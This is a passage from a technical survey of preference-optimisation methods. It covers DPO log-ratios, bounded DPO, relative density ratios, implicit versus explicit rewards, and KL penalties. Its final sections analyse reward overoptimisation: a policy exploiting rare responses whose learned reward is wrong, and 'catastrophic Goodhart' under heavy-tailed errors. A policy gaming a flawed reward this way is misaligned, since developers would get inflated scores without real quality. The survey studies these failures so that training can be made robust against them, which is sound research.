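If g_l points in the same direction as g_w but is 1.5 times as long, lowering the rejected response's log-probability also lowers the preferred response's. The rejected response's falls further, so the gap still widens and the loss still decreases.

*Rethinking DPO* reports a decline in the pair's combined probability under a harsher test. Cho, Oh and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Both responses became less likely, and the rejected response's probability fell more steeply. Repeating the data so many times encourages overfitting, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its usual size.

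Besides overfitting, the cause can be a policy with too few parameters, as in the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues. Bounding the ratio would not fix that.

### Distilling an explicit reward

Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to give the gap a finite target. They first train an explicit reward model r on the preference pairs, then train the policy to minimise

( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β[ log w(y₁|x) − log w(y₂|x) ] )².

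If the reward model gives y₁ an 80% chance of winning, the target gap at β = 0.1 is 13.9 nats, and a larger gap increases the loss. The pairs need no labels at this stage, so developers can add as many as they can generate. If the pairs cover all possible responses and the policy can represent any distribution, the policy that minimizes the loss is the optimal policy π* for that reward.

The reward model learns from the same single labels with the same logistic loss, so its scores can also grow too large. Distillation helps because developers can regularise the reward model separately, or stop its training, before its scores become the policy's targets.

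A second proposal keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), which becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that are likely under the reference. In a simplified calculation with the penalty weighted by β/a, the optimal gap is log(a − 1)/β. With a = 5 and β = 0.1, this is 13.9 nats, the same gap as when each label has an 80% chance of being right.

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summarisation with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. They relabelled all the pairs with one reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They then selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, although the true reward tended to favour longer summaries. On sets where the longer summary won half the time or less, every distilled policy beat both DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap. The best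 method on these sets used several reward models with different length biases. The penalty without distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

On ordinary helpfulness data, the gains nearly disappeared. Distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% of comparisons with DPO and lost the same share. The method with several reward models won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. The main evidence for distillation is therefore its robustness to biased data. The experiment does not separate the benefit of a finite gap from the benefit of better reward models.

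### Bounded DPO

Cho and colleagues' method, bounded DPO, limits how much training can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, they replace the policy's probability for that response with a mixture, λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref. In terms of w, the loss becomes

−log σ( β log w(y_w) − β log[ λw(y_l) + 1 − λ ] ).

With λ = 0.5, driving w(y_l) to zero adds at most log 2 (0.69 nats) to the gap. Any further improvement requires making the preferred response more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the preferred response's probability stays at or above 1 − λ times its reference probability.

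Despite the name, the ratio w can still become enormous under Bounded DPO. For a single pair, the optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1, so if the reference gives that response a log-probability of −200 nats, its log-ratio at the optimum is 200 nats. Bounded DPO changes which response contributes most to the gap between the two log-ratios, but developers still need to limit training.

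Other fixes also help keep the preferred response's probability up. DPO+NLL adds the supervised loss on that response. At a common setting, this added loss pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as the DPO loss does, and in the 100-pass test it drove that response's probability towards 100%. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls below its value under the reference model.

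| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Bounded DPO scores highest in each column, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and its margin over the next method is about one point or less.

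### Why DDRO's gradients spike

DDRO, Higuchi and Suzuki's method for learning from unpaired labels, assumes that the reference model is a mixture tp⁺ + (1 − t)p⁻ of the distributions of preferred and non-preferred responses. Its original loss produced gradient spikes. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) attributes this instability to the fitted ratio p⁻/p⁺, which diverges wherever people label responses as bad but never as good.

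When t is one half, the loss on a non-preferred response is −log(2 − w), and its gradient with respect to log w is w/(2 − w). The gradient is 1 at the start of training, 19 when w is 1.9 and 199 when w is 1.99. The spike is at w = 2, and from there onward the loss is undefined. Over a 500-token response, w doubles if the log-probability rises by an average of only 0.0014 nats per token. The gradient therefore explodes if training on preferred responses happens to make a similar non-preferred one twice as likely.

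Higuchi and Suzuki stabilised training by applying the function log σ to the loss on each response, which flattens the gradient where the loss is large. Their proof that the policy converges to p⁺ covers only the original loss.

### Relative density ratio optimization

Takahashi and colleagues keep the mixture assumption but fit a different ratio, p⁺/(tp⁺ + (1 − t)p⁻). A ratio of this kind, whose denominator includes the numerator, is called a relative density ratio. It can't exceed 1/t, where t is the mixing share (α in their notation). If the reference really is the mixture, this ratio is the target for w itself. Applying the logistic loss gives

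(1 + t) log(1 + w) − log w on a preferred response, and (1 − t) log(1 + w) on a non-preferred one.

Each response's contribution to the gradient is a coefficient times the gradient of its log-probability. The coefficients are

c⁺ = (1 + t) · w/(1 + w) − 1 and c⁻ = (1 − t) · w/(1 + w).

A negative coefficient makes the response more likely. Because c⁺ lies between −1 and t, and c⁻ between 0 and 1 − t, no response can dominate an update because of its ratio. Ordinary gradient clipping shortens the combined update, but by then a few extreme responses may already have determined its direction.

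The next table compares coefficient sizes for t = 0.5. The first number in each cell is the upward push on a preferred response, and the second is the downward push on a non-preferred one.

| w | Original DDRO | Stabilised DDRO | Relative ratio (RDRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.86 / 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 1.00 / 19.00 | 0.49 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.33 |

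Stabilised DDRO barely pushes up preferred responses that have become unlikely, and it pushes hardest on those already more likely than under the reference. Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO) does the opposite. Its upward push fades as w approaches 1/t and reverses beyond it. This fits Takahashi and colleagues' results from training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Stabilised DDRO had small gradients but moved far from the reference on both kinds of response, while RDRO had larger gradients but its log-ratios moved less.

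The cap is tight, since at t = 0.1, w can't exceed 10 at the target, or 2.3 nats for a whole response. The experiments used t = 0.39 or 0.5, which cap the log-ratio at 0.94 and 0.69 nats, while Song and colleagues' DPO models had average log-ratios of 45 and 69 nats. But the cap operates only through the preferred responses in the data, and the loss doesn't stop w from exceeding 1/t on other text.

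### What the tighter bound and the experiments establish

Both methods have a bound on the average squared difference between the policy's probabilities and those of p⁺. DDRO's bound is weakened by a factor of 1/m², where m is the smallest positive probability under p⁺, and RDRO's bound lacks this factor. With t = 0.5 and m = 10⁻¹⁰, RDRO's leading coefficient is smaller by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁹.

This improves the theorem, but we still learn little from it about long responses. If p⁺ gives a paragraph a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and the policy gives it 10⁻⁶⁰, the squared difference is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even though the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten billion. The proof also requires the curvature of the loss to stay above a positive minimum, which is true of the logistic loss only while w stays bounded.

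Takahashi and colleagues trained four models on two datasets and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo. The first dataset, UF-G, has one labelled response for each prompt. The second, MIX-14K, has a preferred and a non-preferred response for each prompt, which allows a comparison with DPO.

| Dataset and method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
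|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K, KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| MIX-14K, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| MIX-14K, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO's advantage over DDRO is statistically significant for the two Llama models on UF-G and absent on MIX-14K. DPO, which uses the pairing, does clearly better on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models. RDRO's largest gain over DDRO is on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the 8B Llama model trained on UF-G scores 70% with RDRO and 62% with DDRO.

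The mixture assumption does not hold exactly in either dataset. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the share of good responses can vary between prompts, and they show that changing t has little effect on performance. The larger problem, as in the original DDRO experiments, is that other models wrote many of the responses. A good answer from another model may be e⁵⁰ times as likely under p⁺ as under the reference, and a policy with w at most 1/t can't match that ratio.

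The method can still work when the labelled data follow a mixture q = tp⁺ + (1 − t)p⁻ that differs from the reference, because its loss still has a sensible minimum. The loss pushes w towards p⁺/q, which is the probability that people approve of a response, divided by t. The policy becomes the reference reweighted by approval, as far as normalisation allows. That is a reasonable training goal, but the resulting policy is not p⁺, so the consistency guarantee no longer applies.

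### The price of a bound

Truncation and relative ratios both discard information about the largest ratios. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) uses a 50–50 mixture as the denominator, which caps the ratio at 2 and makes neural networks more numerically stable. Near the cap, however, very different ordinary ratios become almost equal. An ordinary ratio of 99 becomes 1.98 and one of 199 becomes 1.99, so an error of 0.01 in the relative ratio can make one look like the other.

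Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work out how to recover an ordinary ratio that has no upper limit. They estimate the relative ratio φ, truncate it below its cap, and convert it back with

r = (1 − t)φ / (1 − tφ).

Truncation keeps the final estimate below a threshold D, which must grow with the sample size n to avoid a permanent bias. If D is too high, conversion turns small errors near the threshold into huge ones.

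Their theorem sets D = n^ν with ν = 2ι/(m(2ι + 1)), where ι measures the smoothness of the relative ratio and m is the order of a moment of the true ratio that must be finite (the average of its m-th power). The error then shrinks at the rate n^(−s), where

s = (1 − 4/m) · ι/(2ι + 1).

The rate is positive only if m exceeds 4, so the guarantee does not cover ratios whose higher moments are infinite. With ι = 1 and m = 8, a million samples from each distribution allow a threshold of only about 3.2, and a threshold of 10 requires a trillion. These thresholds come from a worst-case analysis of kernel methods and do not transfer directly to language models, but they show how much data it takes to justify reporting large ratios, even for smooth functions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation, truncation and conversion each add bias, but they offer no correction.

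Early stopping requires no new loss, and it is one of the regularisers for which the rate holds in Liu and colleagues' analysis. In that analysis, the right stopping time depends on ι, which nobody knows for text. In preference training, the same stopping time also has to be used for every pair, and the final gap depends on the learning rate and the number of passes as well as the strength of people's preferences.

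Distillation preserves differences between large ratios if the reward model has learned them, but it requires training that model and inherits its errors. RDRO needs no second model, but its target gives the same w to every response that everyone approves of. This may be acceptable when developers only want a better policy, but it is a more serious loss when they plan to use log w as a reward, because log w can't distinguish an excellent answer from one just good enough for everyone to approve.

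## How well does the log-ratio work as a reward on unfamiliar responses?

A developer who uses β log w as a reward will mostly apply it to responses that nobody has compared. The usual alternative is an explicit reward model, a language model with an added output for a score. Both can learn from the same preference pairs, so comparing their accuracy on new pairs is a fair test of β log w as an implicit reward.

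### Implicit and explicit rewards on new data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward on one preference dataset, then measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher score on test pairs from that dataset and from five others. They repeated this with three training datasets and three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

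On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. But across five settings in which the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was only 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

Two of those settings each changed only one thing. In one, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback but had Llama 3 models generate new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second change is hard to avoid because a policy's responses change as it trains.

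A small loss of accuracy can matter more when a model trains on its own labels. After ordinary DPO, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds of DPO raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new responses, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward labelled them.

The gap is larger on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, a DPO-trained Llama model, picks the right response in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters. The two models had different training data, so the way they compute the score can't explain the whole difference.

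### How one training pair changes other scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues isolate that factor in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training both kinds of reward from the same network, with the same pairs and the same loss. The network turns text into a vector h, its hidden representation. A language model multiplies h by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary to get the next-token logits. An explicit reward model replaces the matrix with a single vector u and computes the score u·h(x,y), where h(x,y) is the representation of the prompt x and the whole response y.

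Suppose that training changes only u or the matrix and leaves the hidden representations fixed. One gradient step on a pair (y_w, y_l) then changes the explicit score of another response y by

Δr(x,y) = η g · h(x,y)·[ h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) ],

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model gets better at ranking the pair. The wording of y matters only through its representation. If the network represents two phrasings of an answer similarly, their scores move together.

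The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of positions, one in y and one in a training response. Each term is the inner product of the hidden representations at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient

ρ = 1[a = b] − p_b(a) − p_a(b) + Σ_v p_a(v) p_b(v).

Here a is the token in y, b is the token in the training response, and p_a and p_b are the model's next-token distributions at their positions. The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The sum adds the terms for the preferred response and subtracts those for the rejected one. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens, but it is often negative for different tokens that would each be plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

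Single-word answers show the effect. Suppose a model gives "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". Suppose also that the explicit model represents these answers as (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), respectively, so the first coordinate separates agreement from disagreement. The table omits the factors common to each column, so values can only be compared within a column.

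| Answer | In the training pair? | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Preferred | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| No | Rejected | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Sure | No | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Nope | No | −0.2 | −1.6 |

The implicit reward learns to rank the training pair, but it lowers the scores of the unseen responses "Sure" and "Nope" by the same amount, so it never learns to tell them apart. Razin and colleagues prove that this continues throughout training when responses are single tokens and representations are fixed. Under these conditions, the implicit reward reaches perfect accuracy on the training pairs but stays at exactly 50% on unseen tokens. The explicit reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations are organised well enough.

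Both models use logistic regression to predict the order of a pair, but their inputs differ. The explicit model's input is the difference between two representations, while the implicit model's input in this setting records which two tokens appeared after the prompt. An explicit score r also defines a density ratio, exp(r/β)/Z, so both models estimate the same target ratio. They can fit the training pairs equally well and still disagree about every other response. The model class, rather than the data, then determines the estimate, as with the uncovered response y3 earlier.

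### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test the theory without freezing the representations, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agree and four dispreferred ones that disagree. After training, both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate.

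An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing: paraphrased disagreement almost always scored higher than paraphrased agreement. In responses of several words, the later tokens follow different text, so the changes may be unequal, whereas they were equal for "Sure" and "Nope". A paraphrase of the preferred response tends to have similar representations to the original, and when ρ is negative, that similarity lowers its score. This was an extreme test because training used only eight response strings.

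In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. They tested each model on changes of wording and on changes of subject.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
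| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does badly when the subject stays the same but the wording changes. The fifth row shows this most clearly, where accuracy falls from 97% to little better than chance on another set of mathematics solutions. The gap on new UltraFeedback pairs is consistent with this, since those responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words.

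In the third row, the implicit reward is ten points more accurate after a change of subject, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. This limits how far we can generalise the findings of Lin and colleagues, whose main comparison covered chat, instructions and summaries but left reasoning and code for later work. The two studies also disagree about new pairs from the training dataset: one found a tie, and the other found a ten-point gap on UltraFeedback. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on the models and training settings, so the 3% average does not apply in every case.

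### Is writing a good answer harder than recognising one?

A common explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers, while an explicit one only has to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 graphs. On new graphs, its implicit reward distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the same model generated no valid routes.

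This makes sense for a density ratio, which can be large while both probabilities are tiny. The policy can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). For example, if the reference produces a correct route once in a billion attempts and δ equals β, a policy that produces a correct route fewer than three times in a billion attempts can still score every correct route above every incorrect one.

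Razin and colleagues also tested two other differences between the models. An implicit reward depends on the representations at every position in the response, while an explicit one normally uses only the last. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The gap remained when they trained explicit models on every position and when they removed the reference from the implicit reward, so neither difference causes it.

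A response can also be scored by asking the model whether it is good and taking the probability that the model answers "Yes". This score generalised about as well as an explicit reward, even though, like the log-ratio, it is computed from token probabilities. The log-ratio therefore seems to generalise poorly because it uses the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

### Log-ratios between existing models

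The best evidence for the log-ratio as a general-purpose judge comes from Dr. SoW (density ratio of strong over weak). Xu and colleagues label preference data with log(π_strong/π_weak), using two existing models and no further training. Their main pair was a DPO-trained Mistral 7B model and the supervised fine-tuned model it came from. This pair's log-ratio scored 77.2% on RewardBench, while the DPO model scored 50.0% when they asked it to pick the better response. The best explicit reward model built on Mistral 7B scored 80.4%, and a leading Llama 3 8B one scored 90.4%.

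These log-ratios usually become more accurate as the gap between the two models' alignment scores widens. In model families trained by repeated rounds of DPO, dividing by a weak base model also worked better than dividing by the previous round's model, which is the denominator in DPO's theory. But with the main DPO model in the numerator, replacing the supervised model in the denominator with the less aligned base model lowered the overall score from 77.2% to 71.9% and the safety score from 82.4% to 62.8%, possibly because the ratio to the base model also includes everything that supervised fine-tuning changed, such as format and style.

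Xu and colleagues improved the log-ratio's RewardBench score by adding instructions and examples to the prompt before computing both probabilities. Another language model classifies each request as safety, reasoning or general chat, and the first two types get their own instructions. This raised the overall score to 82.6%. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 91.0% on safety and from 73.8% to 88.0% on reasoning, but fell from 60.5% to 56.8% on difficult chat. They designed the instructions around RewardBench's categories, so the improvement may be smaller on requests that don't fit those categories.

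The labels were also useful for training. Xu and colleagues generated 32 responses per prompt with Llama 3 8B Instruct, labeled them with different rewards, and trained the model on the resulting preferences. Arena-Hard, one of the two benchmarks in the table, consists of difficult user requests.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
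| None (starting model) | 22.9% | 22.3% | 596 |
| Supervised model over base model | 23.3% | 23.5% | 564 |
| DPO model over supervised model | 39.9% | 34.6% | 571 |
| The same, with added instructions | 40.7% | 37.4% | 643 |
| Explicit reward model (Llama 3 8B) | 55.2% | 30.6% | 475 |

The explicit model's labels produced much better results on AlpacaEval 2, while the log-ratio's labels did better on Arena-Hard. The log-ratio's labels also led to longer answers, which may explain part of the disagreement, since only the AlpacaEval figure is corrected for length.

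*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a strong linear correlation between implicit and explicit rewards on responses sampled from small Llama and Qwen models. Its method generates responses by favouring tokens with a high log-ratio between a 3-billion-parameter model after DPO and the same model before it, then trains a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model on those responses. This improved the larger model by about 16.5% on average. The method considers only tokens that are fairly likely under the DPO-trained model, so the experiment provides little evidence about responses that this model would rarely write.

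### Scoring individual steps

Because log w is a sum over tokens, it also scores each step of a mathematical solution or an agent's task with no extra computation. These scores are attractive because human labels for individual steps are expensive. However, the sum has a length bias. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to one competition problem from a model trained with reinforcement learning. They found that the log-ratio against its base model tended to rise with length for both right and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions are usually longer, so they often scored higher.

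For text sampled from the policy, the total log-ratio tends to grow with length because the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a solution of 2,000 tokens scores 20 nats and one of 8,000 tokens scores 80, even if neither contains anything that deserves a reward. Dividing by length removes this effect, but the result is no longer the log of the response's density ratio.

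Another problem is that some methods train the score by fitting a solution's total log-ratio to whether its final answer is correct. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this leaves the scores of individual steps nearly unconstrained. A three-step solution with step scores of 2, 2 and 2 has the same total, and therefore the same loss, as one with scores of 8, −4 and 2, even though the −4 indicates a mistake in the middle step.

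Their remedy is to train the average log-ratio, taken up to each point in a solution, to predict whether the finished solution will be correct. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in reasoning, this raised a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 score to 39.1, from 27.8 with DPO and 25.4 with training on whole solutions. Accuracy at picking the best of several complete solutions improved much less, to 28.1%, from 25.1% and 26.3% respectively. A log-ratio trained without this remedy can thus rank whole solutions almost as well as one trained with it, while assigning credit to the wrong steps.

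Yang and colleagues use the log-ratio of a single unused token at the end of the solution instead of summing over the response's tokens. They train β times that log-ratio to equal 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, a correct solution should raise the token's log-probability by 10 nats, from about −23 to −13, which is still too low for the token to appear often in generated text. The reference model's log-probability for the token is nearly the same for every solution, so they replace it with a constant.

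A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way judged its own mathematics solutions with an average F1 score of 79.6, compared with 80.0 for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. In general reasoning, its score during training was only 65 to 70. This may be partly because the training target there came from a weaker verifier.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-ratio for agents without any additional training. It proves that at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, β times a token's log-ratio equals its advantage, which is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. This holds even when a tool or a user responds unpredictably.

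However, the log-ratio summed over a whole task no longer recovers the total reward, because it leaves out luck. Suppose a web search is equally likely to leave an agent with a 90% or a 10% chance of success. A good result raises the agent's chance from 50% to 90%, but the log-ratio doesn't include that gain. The log-ratio is therefore a poor record of the reward, though it may be a good measure of the agent's decisions.

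Oh and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks with four model families. It was better than trained reward models at choosing the best of eight attempts and at predicting whether an attempt had failed. It did almost as well as a method trained for the task at finding the step where a group of agents went wrong. These results are encouraging, but Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, which a developer without labelled examples could not do.

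The theory also fits the tested models only loosely. Developers rarely release the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, so Oh and colleagues instead used public pairs such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base model. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also clip the policy's probability ratios during updates instead of using a KL penalty. The proof for these algorithms assumes that the policy stays very close to the reference. But clipping limits each update relative to a recent policy, so many small updates can add up to a large change.

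### When can the score be trusted?

The mathematics results show that high accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset does not guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar responses. A developer can test for dependence on wording, without new human labels, by having another model paraphrase both responses in each labelled pair and checking whether the implicit reward still gives the same one the higher score. A separate check on pairs where the better response is shorter would reveal a bias toward longer responses.

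The required accuracy also depends on the use. Choosing the best of many responses is harder than choosing between two, because a single bad response with an inflated score is enough to cause a mistake. On *RMGAP*, the implicit reward's accuracy falls from 55.4% on pairs to 31.1% on choosing the best of several responses, while the explicit model's falls from 70.0% to 49.2%. Reinforcement learning is similarly sensitive to inflated scores, since it keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores highest. The most direct test of the reward in that setting is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's current responses.

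When a developer uses the ratio between two existing models, those models should differ in the quality the developer wants to measure, and a labelled sample should confirm that the ratio tracks that quality. For step-level scores, the sample must include labelled steps, because a reward can rank whole solutions correctly while crediting the wrong steps. If the log-ratio fails these tests, an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs is usually the better choice for reworded responses. The two rewards need a separate comparison on new subjects, because the log-ratio was more accurate when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code.

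## What does a KL penalty to the reference control, and what does it miss?

Every learned reward is wrong on some responses, and reinforcement learning tends to steer the policy toward those it scores too high. Developers penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference to keep the policy on responses where the reward is reasonably accurate. This divergence is the average of log w over the policy's responses, so limiting it does not limit the largest w. A response that the policy rarely writes adds little to the average even if its w is very large.

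### The price of a rare response

Suppose a policy copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular response, to which the reference gives a probability of 10⁻¹². The ratio for that response is 10¹⁰, and the two divergences are

KL = 0.01 · log(10¹⁰) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.22 nats

χ² = 0.01² / 10⁻¹² + 0.99² − 1 ≈ 10⁸.

If the response were a million times rarer under the reference, the KL divergence would rise only to 0.36 nats, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to 10¹⁴. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that the KL penalty on a response grows linearly with its log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

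A finite KL divergence does guarantee that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible under the policy. For everything else, the guarantee weakens slowly as the budget grows. A policy that gives probability p to a response with reference probability q has a KL divergence of at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

With q = 10⁻¹², a budget of 0.22 nats keeps p at or below 1%, and a budget of 10 nats allows 39%. A 1% chance may be acceptable for a clumsy summary, but not for instructions that get someone killed.

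The reward error doesn't have to be large to make this move worthwhile. At β = 0.1, if this response's reward is 2.3 higher than that of ordinary responses, the optimal policy raises its probability from one in a trillion to about 1%.

The chi-squared divergence is the better guide to how much a reward error can cost. Let e be the error of the learned reward on a response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

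E_π|e| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_ref[e²]).

Suppose the reward is correct everywhere except on the rare response, where it is too high by 10. Its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is 0.00001, too small for any realistic test to detect. The policy that writes the rare response 1% of the time has an average reward error of 0.1, exactly equal to the bound. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty offsets only 0.022 of that error.

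Laidlaw and colleagues turn the same reasoning into a lower bound on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned reward and the true one over the reference's responses, and measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

With ρ = 0.8, any learned gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement when χ² = 1, but the gain would have to exceed 6,000 standard deviations when χ² = 10⁸.

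### Catastrophic Goodhart

How much a policy can exploit a small KL budget depends on how extreme the reward errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's real value and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0, as it does for power laws. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any reward level and any positive KL budget, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence from the reference below that budget.

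The construction picks a threshold t and gives the responses with reward above t a total probability of c/t, leaving relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. This raises the average reward by about c or more. If F(t) is the reference's probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence from the reference is roughly (c/t) · log(1/F(t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. The table shows this calculation for c = 10, with one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed reward.

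| Threshold t | Probability above t | KL, F(t) = t⁻³ | χ², F(t) = t⁻³ | KL, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10⁴ | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 10⁵ | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls almost to zero while the chi-squared divergence grows. With the light tail, the KL divergence approaches 10 nats, and gaining 10 units of reward by any method requires at least 7.6 nats.

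Suppose V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed. A policy with KL divergence near zero can't have an average V much above the reference's, but its learned reward can be very large. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove an opposite result. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average real value grow without limit. Independence matters a great deal here. In their counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution, and X is a wider normal variable when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V. But selecting for very high U selects responses with large errors, whose real value is never above 1. (They give the limiting average of V as 0.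 It should be 1, which still rules out unlimited growth.)

The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on the training dynamics. A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still a useful approximation if the rewards are extreme enough.

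To see whether they do, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers then used an adversarial method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would therefore have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

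So these reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests, but does not prove, that their errors are light-tailed too. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had shown in 2023 that training hard against a learned reward eventually lowers real quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and real quality are not independent. If they are right, a KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

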